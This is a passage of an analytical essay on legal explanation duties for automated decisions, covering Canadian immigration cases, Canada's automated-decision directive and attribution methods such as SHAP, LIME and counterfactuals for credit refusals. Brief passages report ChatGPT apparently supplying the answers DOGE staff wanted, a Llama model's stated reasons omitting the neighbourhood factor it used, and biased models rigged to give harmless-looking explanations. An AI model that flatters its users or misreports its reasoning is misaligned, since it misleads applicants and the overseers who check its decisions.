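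It is less clear how much ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, so it might have cancelled most of the others whatever ChatGPT had answered. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the men wanted and supplied it. That is speculation, but asking whether something relates "at all" to a topic does encourage a yes. If the men had largely made up their minds, ChatGPT was mainly supplying reasons for their decision.

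When a model actually makes a decision, the decision is legally defective because the official whom the legislature chose has not exercised her judgment. It may also be defective because it relied on a factor the statute excludes, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, even if that factor does not appear in the model's stated reasons.

### When the model writes up an official's decision

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist who researches the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, reports that the refusal letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work or claimed to. According to a disclaimer in the letter, the department had used generative AI in the review and an officer had verified its output. The department said AI had not made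 or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department reopened the case after her lawyer complained.

The officer may have read Adé's real job description, refused her for another reason and let the software describe her work wrongly in the letter. In that case the reasons were false, though the decision might have been defensible. Or the officer may have relied on a false summary, in which case the decision itself rested on a mistake of fact. The letter would look the same either way, so a court would need to see what was on the officer's screen. IRCC had ruled out using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications in an earlier briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

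AI summaries can be faulty often enough to matter. Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarised asylum interviews, and its 2025 evaluation found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. It removed those summaries from the trial, but a busy official might not have noticed their faults.

Canadian courts have already heard challenges to decisions made with software that helps officials write reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews cases about Chinook, which displays immigration files in a spreadsheet and helps officers prepare their reasons. The immigration department says that Chinook does not use AI to make decisions. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court held that a decision is not unreasonable merely because an officer had such help. In *Raja* (2023),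 it rejected another challenge because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had caused an error in his case.

Applicants have had more success challenging the reasons themselves. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a student's application were mostly stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The court accepted that officers may use stock phrases, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. It also overturned the refusals in *Khosravi* (2023) and *Mehrara* (2024), where the officers had not properly answered the applicants' detailed explanations of their study plans.

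This approach works well for stock phrases, because a judge can see that they do not respond to the applicant. It will probably work less well for reasons written by language models. A model with access to Khosravi's file could have explained in detail why her study plan was unconvincing, even if the officer had never read it. The reasons would look adequate, and the court would have lost its best evidence that nobody had considered the application.

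Using a language model to draft reasons can also hide an unlawful ground. Suppose a housing officer rejects a woman's application because he found her rude on the phone. He types "refuse" and asks a model to write the letter. The model has the statute and the file, so it produces a lawful reason, such as insufficient need. The letter has the same date as the decision, but its reason was still made up afterwards, like the one the Commission's lawyers offered in *Chenery*. The officer may not even be lying, because he may read the draft and sincerely agree with it.

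Courts can detect this only if authorities keep more than the final letter. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had reviewed the application. In *Mehrara*, the judge did not need the material that Chinook had generated, but warned that systematically deleting it may not be good practice. An authority could also have its officers briefly write down their grounds before a model processes the file, and keep those notes with the prompts and drafts. A court could then check whether the reasons in the letter were the officer's or had been replaced by the model's output.

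## How much explanation is owed

An authority that keeps its prompts, drafts and officers' notes could explain a refusal in anything from three sentences to three hundred pages. The law rarely sets a length, so a deployer has to work out how much explanation to give.

### What existing law makes it depend on

A bank that refuses a loan can start with the minimum explanation that each applicable law requires. It must give an American applicant the principal reasons, usually no more than four. It must give an applicant in the EU an account of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, which takes a longer letter. If a public authority makes the decision, how much it must explain also depends on the stakes, under *Vavilov*, and on what the person argued.

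These requirements do not depend on how complex the model is, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that complexity does not excuse a deployer from explaining a decision. Most existing law therefore applies the same duty to every system and leaves the deployer to find one that can meet it.

A few provisions do require less when a system is hard to explain. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, requires a developer's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. A developer whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. A bank using the system would still have to explain its decision, but could lack the information to do so.

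Rules that demand more of complex systems are also uncommon. Canada's federal government has one, as part of the clearest graded standard so far.

### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive defines procedural fairness as a standard that rises with the significance of a decision, and its own requirements rise in a similar way. It is government policy, not a statute, and it does not bind banks, provinces or the Canada Revenue Agency.

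According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that replaces or assists an official's judgment. That includes a language model that summarises an applicant's file for the officer who decides eligibility. Colorado may exempt such a tool. The directive excludes programs that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, so it imposes no duties on the use of the simplest systems.

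Before putting a system into use, a department completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of those points the system scores determines its level, which in turn determines what explanation the department must give. The table gives the explanation requirements from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments that took effect in June 2025.

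| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Explanation | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | A general account on a public website | The system may |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The public account, and individual reasons with any refusal | The system may |
| III | High | 51–75% | Same as Level II | A human |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Same as Level II | A human |

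The public account must cover the system's role, the data it uses and their sources, how it evaluates the data, and the results of any audits. From Level II, anyone the department refuses a benefit or service must also get a plain-language reason for the decision. This must include the main factors behind the system's output, with details such as their weights, and how officers used that output. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply with the amended directive, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

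The directive therefore requires more explanation at Level II than at Level I, but no more at Levels III and IV. At those levels it adds other safeguards, such as a human decision-maker and, for Level IV, approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A man who loses his only income may still be entitled to fuller reasons than the directive requires, because the general law also applies.

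Most of the points in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment come from questions about data (up to 55) and effects on people (up to 52). Questions about the algorithm are worth at most 15, or 9% of the total. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether the algorithm will be hard to explain and whether it will keep learning in use. Choosing an opaque model can push a department into a higher level, but only if its score was already near the boundary.

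Departments score themselves, and an official who does not know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". A department that has never checked whether it can explain its model may therefore score lower than one that has checked and found that it cannot.

A department can also reduce its score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. For example, a system with 48 risk points would score 28%, which is Level II. The deduction would lower its score to 24%, which is Level I, so the department would no longer owe individual reasons under the directive. Some of the safeguard questions concern the system's ability to produce reasons, but the department could probably do badly on those and still qualify for the deduction.

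The levels determine who gets individual reasons, but not how good those reasons must be. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a person who had worked on the directive told members of Parliament that departments had wanted to know what bar they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. The directive originally required only a "meaningful explanation". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified explanation as a challenge, and the 2023 version of the directive listed what to include. But neither that list nor the later draft specifies how a department should show that the factors it names produced the result.

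### One benefit decision

Canada's employment department used a machine learning model on a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicted whether a recalculation would raise the claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims with no predicted change and have staff work on the others.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for every answer. The system scored 27, of which 14 came from questions about data, including 4 for using personal information, 4 for combining several sources, and the rest for smaller items. Public scrutiny of the programme and the replacement of a human decision added 3 points each. The department rated the effects on claimants' rights, health and finances as minimal, which added 1 point each. The system scored nothing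 for opacity because the department answered that the model would not be difficult to explain.

Under the version of the tool in use at the time, 27 points put the system in Level II, so the department owed an explanation with any decision that denied a benefit. Yet the department answered that the system could not produce reasons and that its records could not help staff write them. It lost points for safeguards because of these answers, but its duty to explain did not change. It could still have met that duty if staff understood the model well enough to write reasons themselves, but they would have had to do so for each claimant.

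It is unclear whether closing a claim counts as denying a benefit. If the model wrongly predicted no change for a woman who was entitled to a higher rate, she would have lost money without receiving a refusal, so she might never have known there was anything to explain. The department estimated the median loss in such cases at $300 and the average at $900.

The public account could have misled her too. The department wrote that the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims that would not change, but also that only about 10% of claims would change. Depending on what it meant by accuracy, assuming that no claim would change might have been right just as often. Readers learn very little from a general explanation that gives an accuracy figure without this comparison.

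The department's level also depended on when it filled in the form. A second unemployment insurance model in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored 30 points but fell in Level I, probably because a later version of the questionnaire had a higher maximum score. Its claimants were entitled only to the public account, although officers would do the recalculation for anyone who asked about their file, which would be worth more to many claimants than an explanation.

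### Two rules about the system itself

In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's Conseil constitutionnel upheld, on conditions, a new law that let authorities make more decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. An authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Conseil therefore concluded that an authority may not decide solely by an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

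Read literally, this does not prohibit most language models, because their parameters stay fixed while they are in use and an authority could test and approve each new version. But the Council's reason for the prohibition still applies to them, because an authority that cannot explain a fixed model lacks the control the Council required. An authority would also have trouble if its supplier replaced the model without notice, or if the system kept notes on past cases and used them in later ones, since the rules would then change without the authority's approval.

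The prohibition covers only decisions based solely on the algorithm. An authority can avoid it by having an official decide with the algorithm's help, which again raises the question of whether the official really decided.

The EU AI Act uses the size of a model for a different purpose. It imposes extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of smaller general-purpose models also have to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data.

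None of these duties entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) contrasts the GDPR's focus on individual rights with the AI Act's focus on systemic risks and technical governance, and the compute threshold clearly reflects the AI Act's focus. A bank could learn from the documentation what a model is for and where it tends to fail, but not why the model refused a particular customer.

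The threshold would also be a poor guide to which models are hard to explain. Llama-3.1-8B, which Agarwal and colleagues tested on mortgage applications, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or fragment, or about 7 × 10^23 operations in total. That is about one fourteenth of the threshold, yet the model's stated reasons left out the effect of an applicant's neighbourhood. The EU chose the threshold to identify models that could do widespread harm, and it should not also be used to measure how much explanation people need.

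### Arguments for and against proportional standards

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that the law should require explanations only where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. A company that had to explain why its smart toaster stopped when it did might not build the toaster. But a slightly less accurate loan system may be acceptable if that makes it possible to check that the system does not discriminate.

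They find that the law generally requires an explanation when three conditions are met: the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. For most purposes the toaster does not meet the first two conditions, while a refused mortgage easily does.

The last condition fits automated decisions poorly because a loan applicant, like the prisoners in *Doody*, may need the reasons before she can suspect an error. The condition makes more sense if it applies to the system as a whole. When tests show that a tool produces faulty summaries, as the Home Office's tests did, everyone whose file went through it has some reason to suspect an error.

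Proportional standards can also make explanations easier to understand. Someone who is refused a parking permit probably wants to know which requirement they didn't meet, and a ten-page account would make that hard to find. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for a similar reason that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation.

In 2021, National Magazine's *Protecting privacy in the era of AI* recommended a "sliding scale" of explanations for private companies, modelled on the Canadian directive. A bill then before Parliament would have required companies to explain automated decisions, but it did not define an explanation. The article favours a scale partly because companies would know what to do. This seems right, since companies under a vague duty that covers every decision tend to send everyone the same vague letter.

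The main objection to a proportional standard is that deployers could use it to excuse themselves. If the standard took into account how expensive a decision was to explain, a bank that switched to a language model would spend less on both staff and explanations, and customers who had no say in the switch would be given less explanation.

Fines may be too small to make large lenders choose systems they can explain. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give customers proper reasons for automated credit card refusals. A large lender could save more than that by automating its decisions.

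A standard that depends only on the stakes avoids this problem, since a bank cannot lower the stakes of a mortgage by buying a different model. But the assessment of the stakes can depend on who makes it. Canada's employment department judged a loss of $300 to be minimal, which may have been true for the median claimant, but a claimant who was behind on her rent might have disagreed. Stakes can also add up across deployers. When several lenders refuse the same person a small loan, as happened to the woman in the Bayreuth case, each can regard its own decision as minor, although together they have shut her out of borrowing.

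The arguments for proportional standards are convincing about how much detail an explanation needs. A letter explaining a low-stakes decision can be short, and the deployer can reasonably check it less thoroughly. The arguments don't justify giving false reasons, or lowering the standard because the deployer chose a system nobody can explain. An authority that lacks the resources to establish any true reason for refusing a permit would do better to use a simpler system.

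### Frontier models

The Canadian directive assigns levels to projects rather than models, and each project needs its own assessment. This handles the versatility of frontier models quite well. The same model could sort a department's post and assess asylum claims, and no single level would fit both uses.

This works only if people use the model for the project the department assessed. Departments must update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. Such a change normally takes a software project, but an officer can change the scope of a general-purpose model by typing a different question. The directive does not apply to a chatbot that helps her draft documents until she asks it whether to approve an application. A government employee used ChatGPT in much this way in the case of the American humanities grants. A department could log what officers ask and check samples,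 or assess each tool according to the most serious use its settings permit.

Departments may also misjudge how hard these tools are to explain. Public Services and Procurement Canada plans to give staff an AI assistant that summarises old pay cases and recommends what to do. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, the department answered that the process would not be difficult to explain, so that question added no points to the system's score. It compared the assistant to someone following a recipe, which fits a program with fixed rules but describes a language model poorly. The system scored 54 points, reduced to 46 for safeguards, and was rated Level II.

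A second difficulty is that an applicant can use perhaps four reasons, whether they summarise a table with twenty rows or a model with a trillion parameters. The letter about the larger model leaves out far more, so the deployer has more freedom to choose reasons that suit its own interests. A longer letter would not help the applicant much. It would be more useful to require better evidence that the four reasons are the right ones, and to make that requirement stricter for models that leave more room for choice. The duty would then grow with the model's complexity without giving the applicant more to read.

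Higher-stakes decisions tend to be harder to explain, so deployers would have the most trouble complying with a stakes-based standard in the cases where it requires the most explanation. A parking permit depends on a few criteria that ordinary software can check. An asylum claim or a disability assessment involves a long file, conflicting documents and legal judgment, which gives authorities more reason to want a frontier model. A model's reasons are hardest to establish in these cases because nobody has a fixed list of factors to test.

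This objection counts strongly against using frontier models for such decisions, but only weakly against the standard. If an authority can't explain why it sent someone back to a country where she may be tortured, the seriousness of the decision is hardly a reason to ask for less. Authorities also usually spend more time and money on each high-stakes case. One that spends several hours of an officer's time on each asylum claim can reasonably rerun a model a hundred times with different parts of the file removed, which would be much harder to justify for a parking permit. Where testing fails, the authority still has other options, such as using the model only to find documents.

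### Layered explanations

A deployer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different readers different explanations. Suppose a department uses a language model to read medical files, and an officer follows its recommendation to refuse a woman a disability benefit. The department could prepare three layers of explanation.

- The woman gets a one-page letter with the officer's reasons, the two documents that mattered most, the model's role, and instructions for appealing.
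- Her lawyer or doctor can get a list of everything in the file, the summary that the officer saw, and the results of rerunning the model without each document. The department also states how often the recommendation changed when it repeated the same run.
- A regulator can get the prompts, the logs and access to the same version of the model, as well as the results for thousands of other claimants.

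Each reader can find errors that the others would miss. The woman may notice that one of the documents belongs to someone else. Her doctor could see that the model misread a diagnosis. Only the regulator could discover that the model recommends refusal more often for claimants who write in a second language.

Parts of this already exist in law. The Canadian directive combines a public account with individual reasons. The Dutch data protection authority makes a similar distinction in draft guidelines, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. Under these guidelines, an organisation should always publish a general explanation, including the overall weighting of factors, usually before it makes a decision. The personal explanation should cover the data used as factors, their weight in that decision, and intermediate steps such as scores. Canada's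 2024 draft also keeps the government's right to test proprietary systems and to let outside auditors review them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice likewise let an authority or court see trade secrets that the customer might not see.

Explaining decisions in layers could also make it easier to tell people less. A department might put a bland reason in the letter and leave the awkward ones for an expert most claimants cannot afford. To prevent this, the letter would have to name the factors that mattered most in the detailed tests, and the regulator would have to check a sample of letters against the test results. Claimants would also need free help to understand the second layer, for example from an advice centre.

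The regulator's layer is the hardest to provide when a department rents its model. The Canadian draft requires departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of the software components they use. A department can do that with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed frontier model is unlikely to hand over its parameters. The department could ask the government's architecture review board for an exception, or negotiate a contract that requires the developer to keep each version available for testing until the appeal period ends. Without either, a regulator investigating a year later might have the prompts and the letter but no model to test them on.

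## Drawing reasons from a scoring model

Finding reasons is easier when a model uses a fixed list of facts about each applicant, because the lender knows which factors to test. The lender can use a model simple enough to read directly, divide the score among the inputs, or search for changes that would have reversed the decision.

### Reading the model directly

A lender with a points table can find the reasons for a decision without estimating them, by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that a similar comparison, with one approved applicant instead of an average, works even when an input's effect follows a curve, as long as the model still adds up the effects.

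A readable model can still be hard to justify. Points tables usually sort numbers into bands, so someone with 23 months of credit history may get fewer points than someone with 24. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, argue that no one could explain such a jump to an applicant. They would also require the score to move in a consistent direction, so that an extra missed payment never improves it. This restriction need not make a model less accurate. On simulated credit card data, their neural network with the restriction predicted defaults slightly better than one without it.

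Direct reading stops working once inputs interact, because the lender then needs a rule for dividing their joint effect.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The most widely used rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a game among cooperating players. In lending, the players are the inputs, and they share the difference between the refused applicant's score and the score of a reference, such as a typical approved applicant. The program starts with the reference's file and swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the swaps, so the program averages over every possible order:

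$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the attribution for input $i$, its share of the difference.
- $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $n$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it. The sum runs over all such groups.
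- $v(S)$ is the model's score for a mixed file, with the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$ and the reference's values for the rest.
- The square bracket is the change in score when input $i$ also switches to the applicant's value.
- The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ switch before $i$. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores. Calculating them exactly requires scoring every possible mixed file, about a million for 20 inputs. For models with hundreds of inputs, lenders estimate the attributions with software such as SHAP.

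### Two faults

Averaging over orders hides how the inputs combine. Suppose an applicant can have two faults, A and B. System one refuses credit only to people who have both, while system two refuses anyone who has at least one. In the table, 1 means an approval and 0 means a refusal.

| Applicant's faults | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
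| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Both systems approve a reference applicant with neither fault and refuse an applicant with both, so faults A and B must together account for a difference of −1. In system one, adding A first changes nothing and adding it after B lowers the result by 1, for an average of −½. In system two, adding A first lowers the result by 1 and adding it after B changes nothing, so the average is also −½. The same reasoning gives B −½ in both systems.

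The attributions are identical, but the applicant needs different advice in each case. She can reverse the refusal by fixing either fault in system one, but has to fix both in system two. She could not tell which system she faces from a letter that gives A and B equal weight. The lender already has this information, because the program scored all four rows of the table before averaging them.

Averaging can also remove useful reasons from a letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the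 credit use would have removed all 4. If the lender's record of her credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank the factors by how much the score improves when each is removed. That works in this example but fails in system two, where removing either fault alone changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. The regional court in Bayreuth dealt with this problem by ordering the credit agency to remove similar items together.

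### Choosing the reference

In their main example, Nair and colleagues used as the reference a very strong applicant whose risk of default was 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, against a limit of 25%. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, she was 3.24 worse than the reference but only 0.22 over the limit. Her short credit history accounted for 1.93 of the gap from the reference and three recent inquiries for 1.01. These figures explain why she was not an excellent applicant, but she needed to close only about 7% of that gap to get credit, and one fewer inquiry might well have been enough.

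Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference near the pass mark, as in one of the two methods in the federal commentary. But people who narrowly passed can differ greatly from one another, so the choice of whom to compare an applicant with still matters. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Switching from 50 people picked at random to the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparisons, changed the leading reason for 7% of applicants.

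One applicant in the simulation had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, so her credit use did not count against her, and the late payment was by far the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but the group used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

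The random group produced a second reason, the age of the applicant's credit file, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation was designed so that, among people using much of their credit, those with newer files were less risky. The reason was therefore faithful to the model, but it would have baffled the applicant.

The better comparison group depends on what the applicant wants to do. If the late payment is real, she cannot undo it, and comparing her with the similar group shows what other people with late payments did better. If it is a mistake in her record, comparing her with the random group makes the error easier to spot.

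### Linked inputs

The mixed files cause problems when inputs depend on one another. For example, the share of credit a person uses is her balance divided by her limit, so a file that combines her balance with a second person's limit and a third person's share may be arithmetically impossible. The model was not trained on any such applicant, so its score for one may mean little.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two ways of filling in the values that the program has not yet switched. The program can take them from the reference regardless of the rest of the file, or use only values that normally occur alongside the applicant's own. The second method avoids impossible files but can attribute part of the score to an input that the model never uses. For example, if a model uses rent but not income, the second method may still give income an attribution,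 because people with low incomes tend to pay low rents. A lender that named income in its notice would then break Regulation B, which allows a lender to name only factors it actually scored.

Lenders can avoid some of these problems by switching linked inputs as a group. Another refused applicant in the study by Nair and colleagues had several overdue debts. Without grouping, the four largest attributions were for accounts overdue in the past year (1.85), the amount overdue (1.71), the length of her credit history (1.57) and accounts overdue in the past six months (0.98). A letter giving these four reasons would have described the same problem three times. With grouping, the attributions were 4.48 for overdue debts and 1.79 for credit history, and nothing else counted against her.

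But groups can be too broad to help. If "revolving credit" is the main reason given, the applicant does not know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. How a lender records a single input can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines what happens when a model receives a number, such as an age, as a band. It warns that a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two explanations is meaningful or just a product of the method.

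### From hundreds of variables to four reasons

A lender then has to turn variables into phrases that an applicant can understand. Most lenders use a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, reports that lenders often automate this step, but that the process relies on their judgment about what to tell people. Broad codes are easier to understand and reveal less to competitors.

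The reasons in the letter can depend on whether the lender groups related variables before or after ranking them. Suppose a model has ten variables about late payments, each adding 0.2 to an applicant's risk score, and four other variables, each about a different matter and each adding 0.5. If the lender picks the four largest variables and then looks up their reason codes, the letter won't mention late payments. If it first adds up the variables under each code, late payments total 2.0 and rank first. Grouping first is better because Regulation B does not let a lender omit a principal reason. If the model has interactions between variables, the lender should compute the attribution for each group as a whole, which may differ from the sum of the variables' separate attributions.

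A lender may apply rules outside its scoring model, such as refusing everyone with a bankruptcy on file, whatever their score. If it explains such a refusal by ranking the model's inputs, every reason it gives could be irrelevant to the decision.

### Disagreement between methods

The best-known alternative to SHAP is LIME, which makes many small changes to an applicant's file, records the model's score for each version, and fits a weighted sum to those scores. The weights serve as the explanation. This works well if the model behaves almost like a weighted sum for people similar to the applicant.

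Such methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted against the applicant and another in which it counted in the applicant's favour. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

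Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed severely about a model that sorted news articles by topic, using each word as an input, and more than they did about models that used tables of facts about people. For the news model, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. This suggests that such methods may be unreliable for explaining decisions based on letters and statements. The results are less relevant to most credit models, because four of the six methods work only on models such as neural networks, not on ensembles of decision trees.

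SHAP and LIME work on tree ensembles, but they can disagree there too. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors across all borrowers, but LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The study also warns against averaging the two rankings, because the average would not reflect a real consensus.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, since each solves a different mathematical problem. This is a good reason for lenders to disclose their method and reference. But a lender still has to send one letter, and some methods are worse at identifying what led to a refusal.

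### Tests of lenders' tools

Blattner and Spiess tested tools from five companies and four versions of SHAP and LIME that their own team set up. They trained models on real American credit records and selected 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have rejected. They then used each tool to identify four factors behind each rejection.

In the first test, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four factors. If those factors explained the rejection, the model should have rejected the matches too. In the second test, they improved the four factors where possible and checked whether the model then approved the applicant. The table shows the average results for complex models, some with hundreds of inputs.

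| How the tool chose the four factors | Matches the model approved (lower is better) | Rejections reversed by the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on complex models, although it did much better on a simple one. Two tools ranked Shapley values by size alone, an apparently minor setting that meant they could list factors that had helped the applicant. The worse of the two found matches that the model approved 24% of the time.

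The four factors chosen by the best tools were usually enough to predict a rejection, but improving them reversed only about one rejection in eight. An applicant who treated her four reasons as a list of things to fix would usually still be rejected.

The good tools often named different variables for the same person, but most of these differences disappeared once Blattner and Spiess grouped related variables. They could not test the reason codes, because the company that supplied the data had hidden the names of some variables. They also had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could show that some tools performed better than others but not that any tool identified the true reasons.

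Reasons can also change when a lender replaces its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares feature rankings across several models of credit card default and treats consistency as vital for adverse action notices. But two models may rely on different patterns, and if they do, faithful reasons should differ too. A lender should worry more if the reasons change when it runs the same method twice on the same model.

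All these tests assume the lender is honest. Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can make a biased model produce harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore test the model directly, for example with matched pairs of applications, rather than rely on the lender's explanations.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual search changes some of the facts in an applicant's file, runs the model again on each altered version, and reports the approved version closest to the real file. For the applicant with two faults, it returns "cure A" or "cure B" in system one and "cure both" in system two, so it distinguishes the two systems, which Shapley values could not do.

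Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. A lender can provide them without revealing how the model works. Counterfactuals can also expose strange rules. In a credit example from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the model refused an applicant but would have approved the same person for a loan just 38 marks larger. An applicant who learned this would have good grounds to question the model.

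To measure closeness, the search has to compare changes in different units, such as a year of credit history and a thousand euros of income. A common method is to divide each change by how much that input varies among past applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) questions whether data about past applicants can settle such comparisons. Incomes vary widely, for example, but that does not make it easy for one person to earn more. The paper also points out that a counterfactual is useful only if the applicant can act on it without harming other parts of her life, and if the lender still uses the same model when she reapplies.

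Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each rejected applicant approved within a year. For complex models, the proposed changes were often not enough unless they were numerous or impractically large. Even changes that were enough could fail in practice. For example, an applicant advised to pay off her credit cards might take out a personal loan to do it, which could cancel much of the benefit.

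### Choosing among counterfactuals

Most refusals have many counterfactuals. If an applicant could change 20 facts, there are 190 possible pairs of changes and 1,140 sets of three, even before considering the size of each change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that the usual criteria for choosing among counterfactuals often conflict. For instance, paying off one large debt changes a single fact by a lot, while small improvements in four areas may leave the file closer to the original.

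This freedom allows a lender to select the counterfactuals that make it look best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that even an outside auditor with full access to the lender's procedure often could not detect this, because so many different choices would have been legitimate. The paper therefore recommends standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on auditors to catch abuse afterwards.

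Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote would let applicants put their own questions to the model, but they acknowledge that someone with a limited number of questions may not know how best to use them. A lender could combine these ideas: decide in advance how it will search for counterfactuals, report the results to every applicant, and then answer a few questions from each.

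It should also tell her whether a change is enough or merely necessary. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods look for changes that are enough to alter the result, and few look for changes that are necessary to alter it. In system one, curing A is enough but not necessary, because curing B would also work. A letter that said only "we would have approved you without A" would be true, but it would probably break Regulation B by leaving out B, which contributed just as much. The lender could instead write, "We refused you because you had both A and B, and we would have approved you with only one of them." In system two it could write, "A and B were each enough for us to refuse you, so you would need to cure both."

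## Asking a language model for its reasons

A lender could also ask a language model to write the letter. How far anyone can trust the letter depends on what made the decision. If a program with explicit rules refused the applicant, the model only has to report how the rules applied to her, and anyone with the rules and her file can check the report exactly. If the model itself refused her, the letter is a self-explanation, meaning the model's own account of why it refused her. Usually nobody can check that account exactly, because nobody knows everything that influenced the decision.

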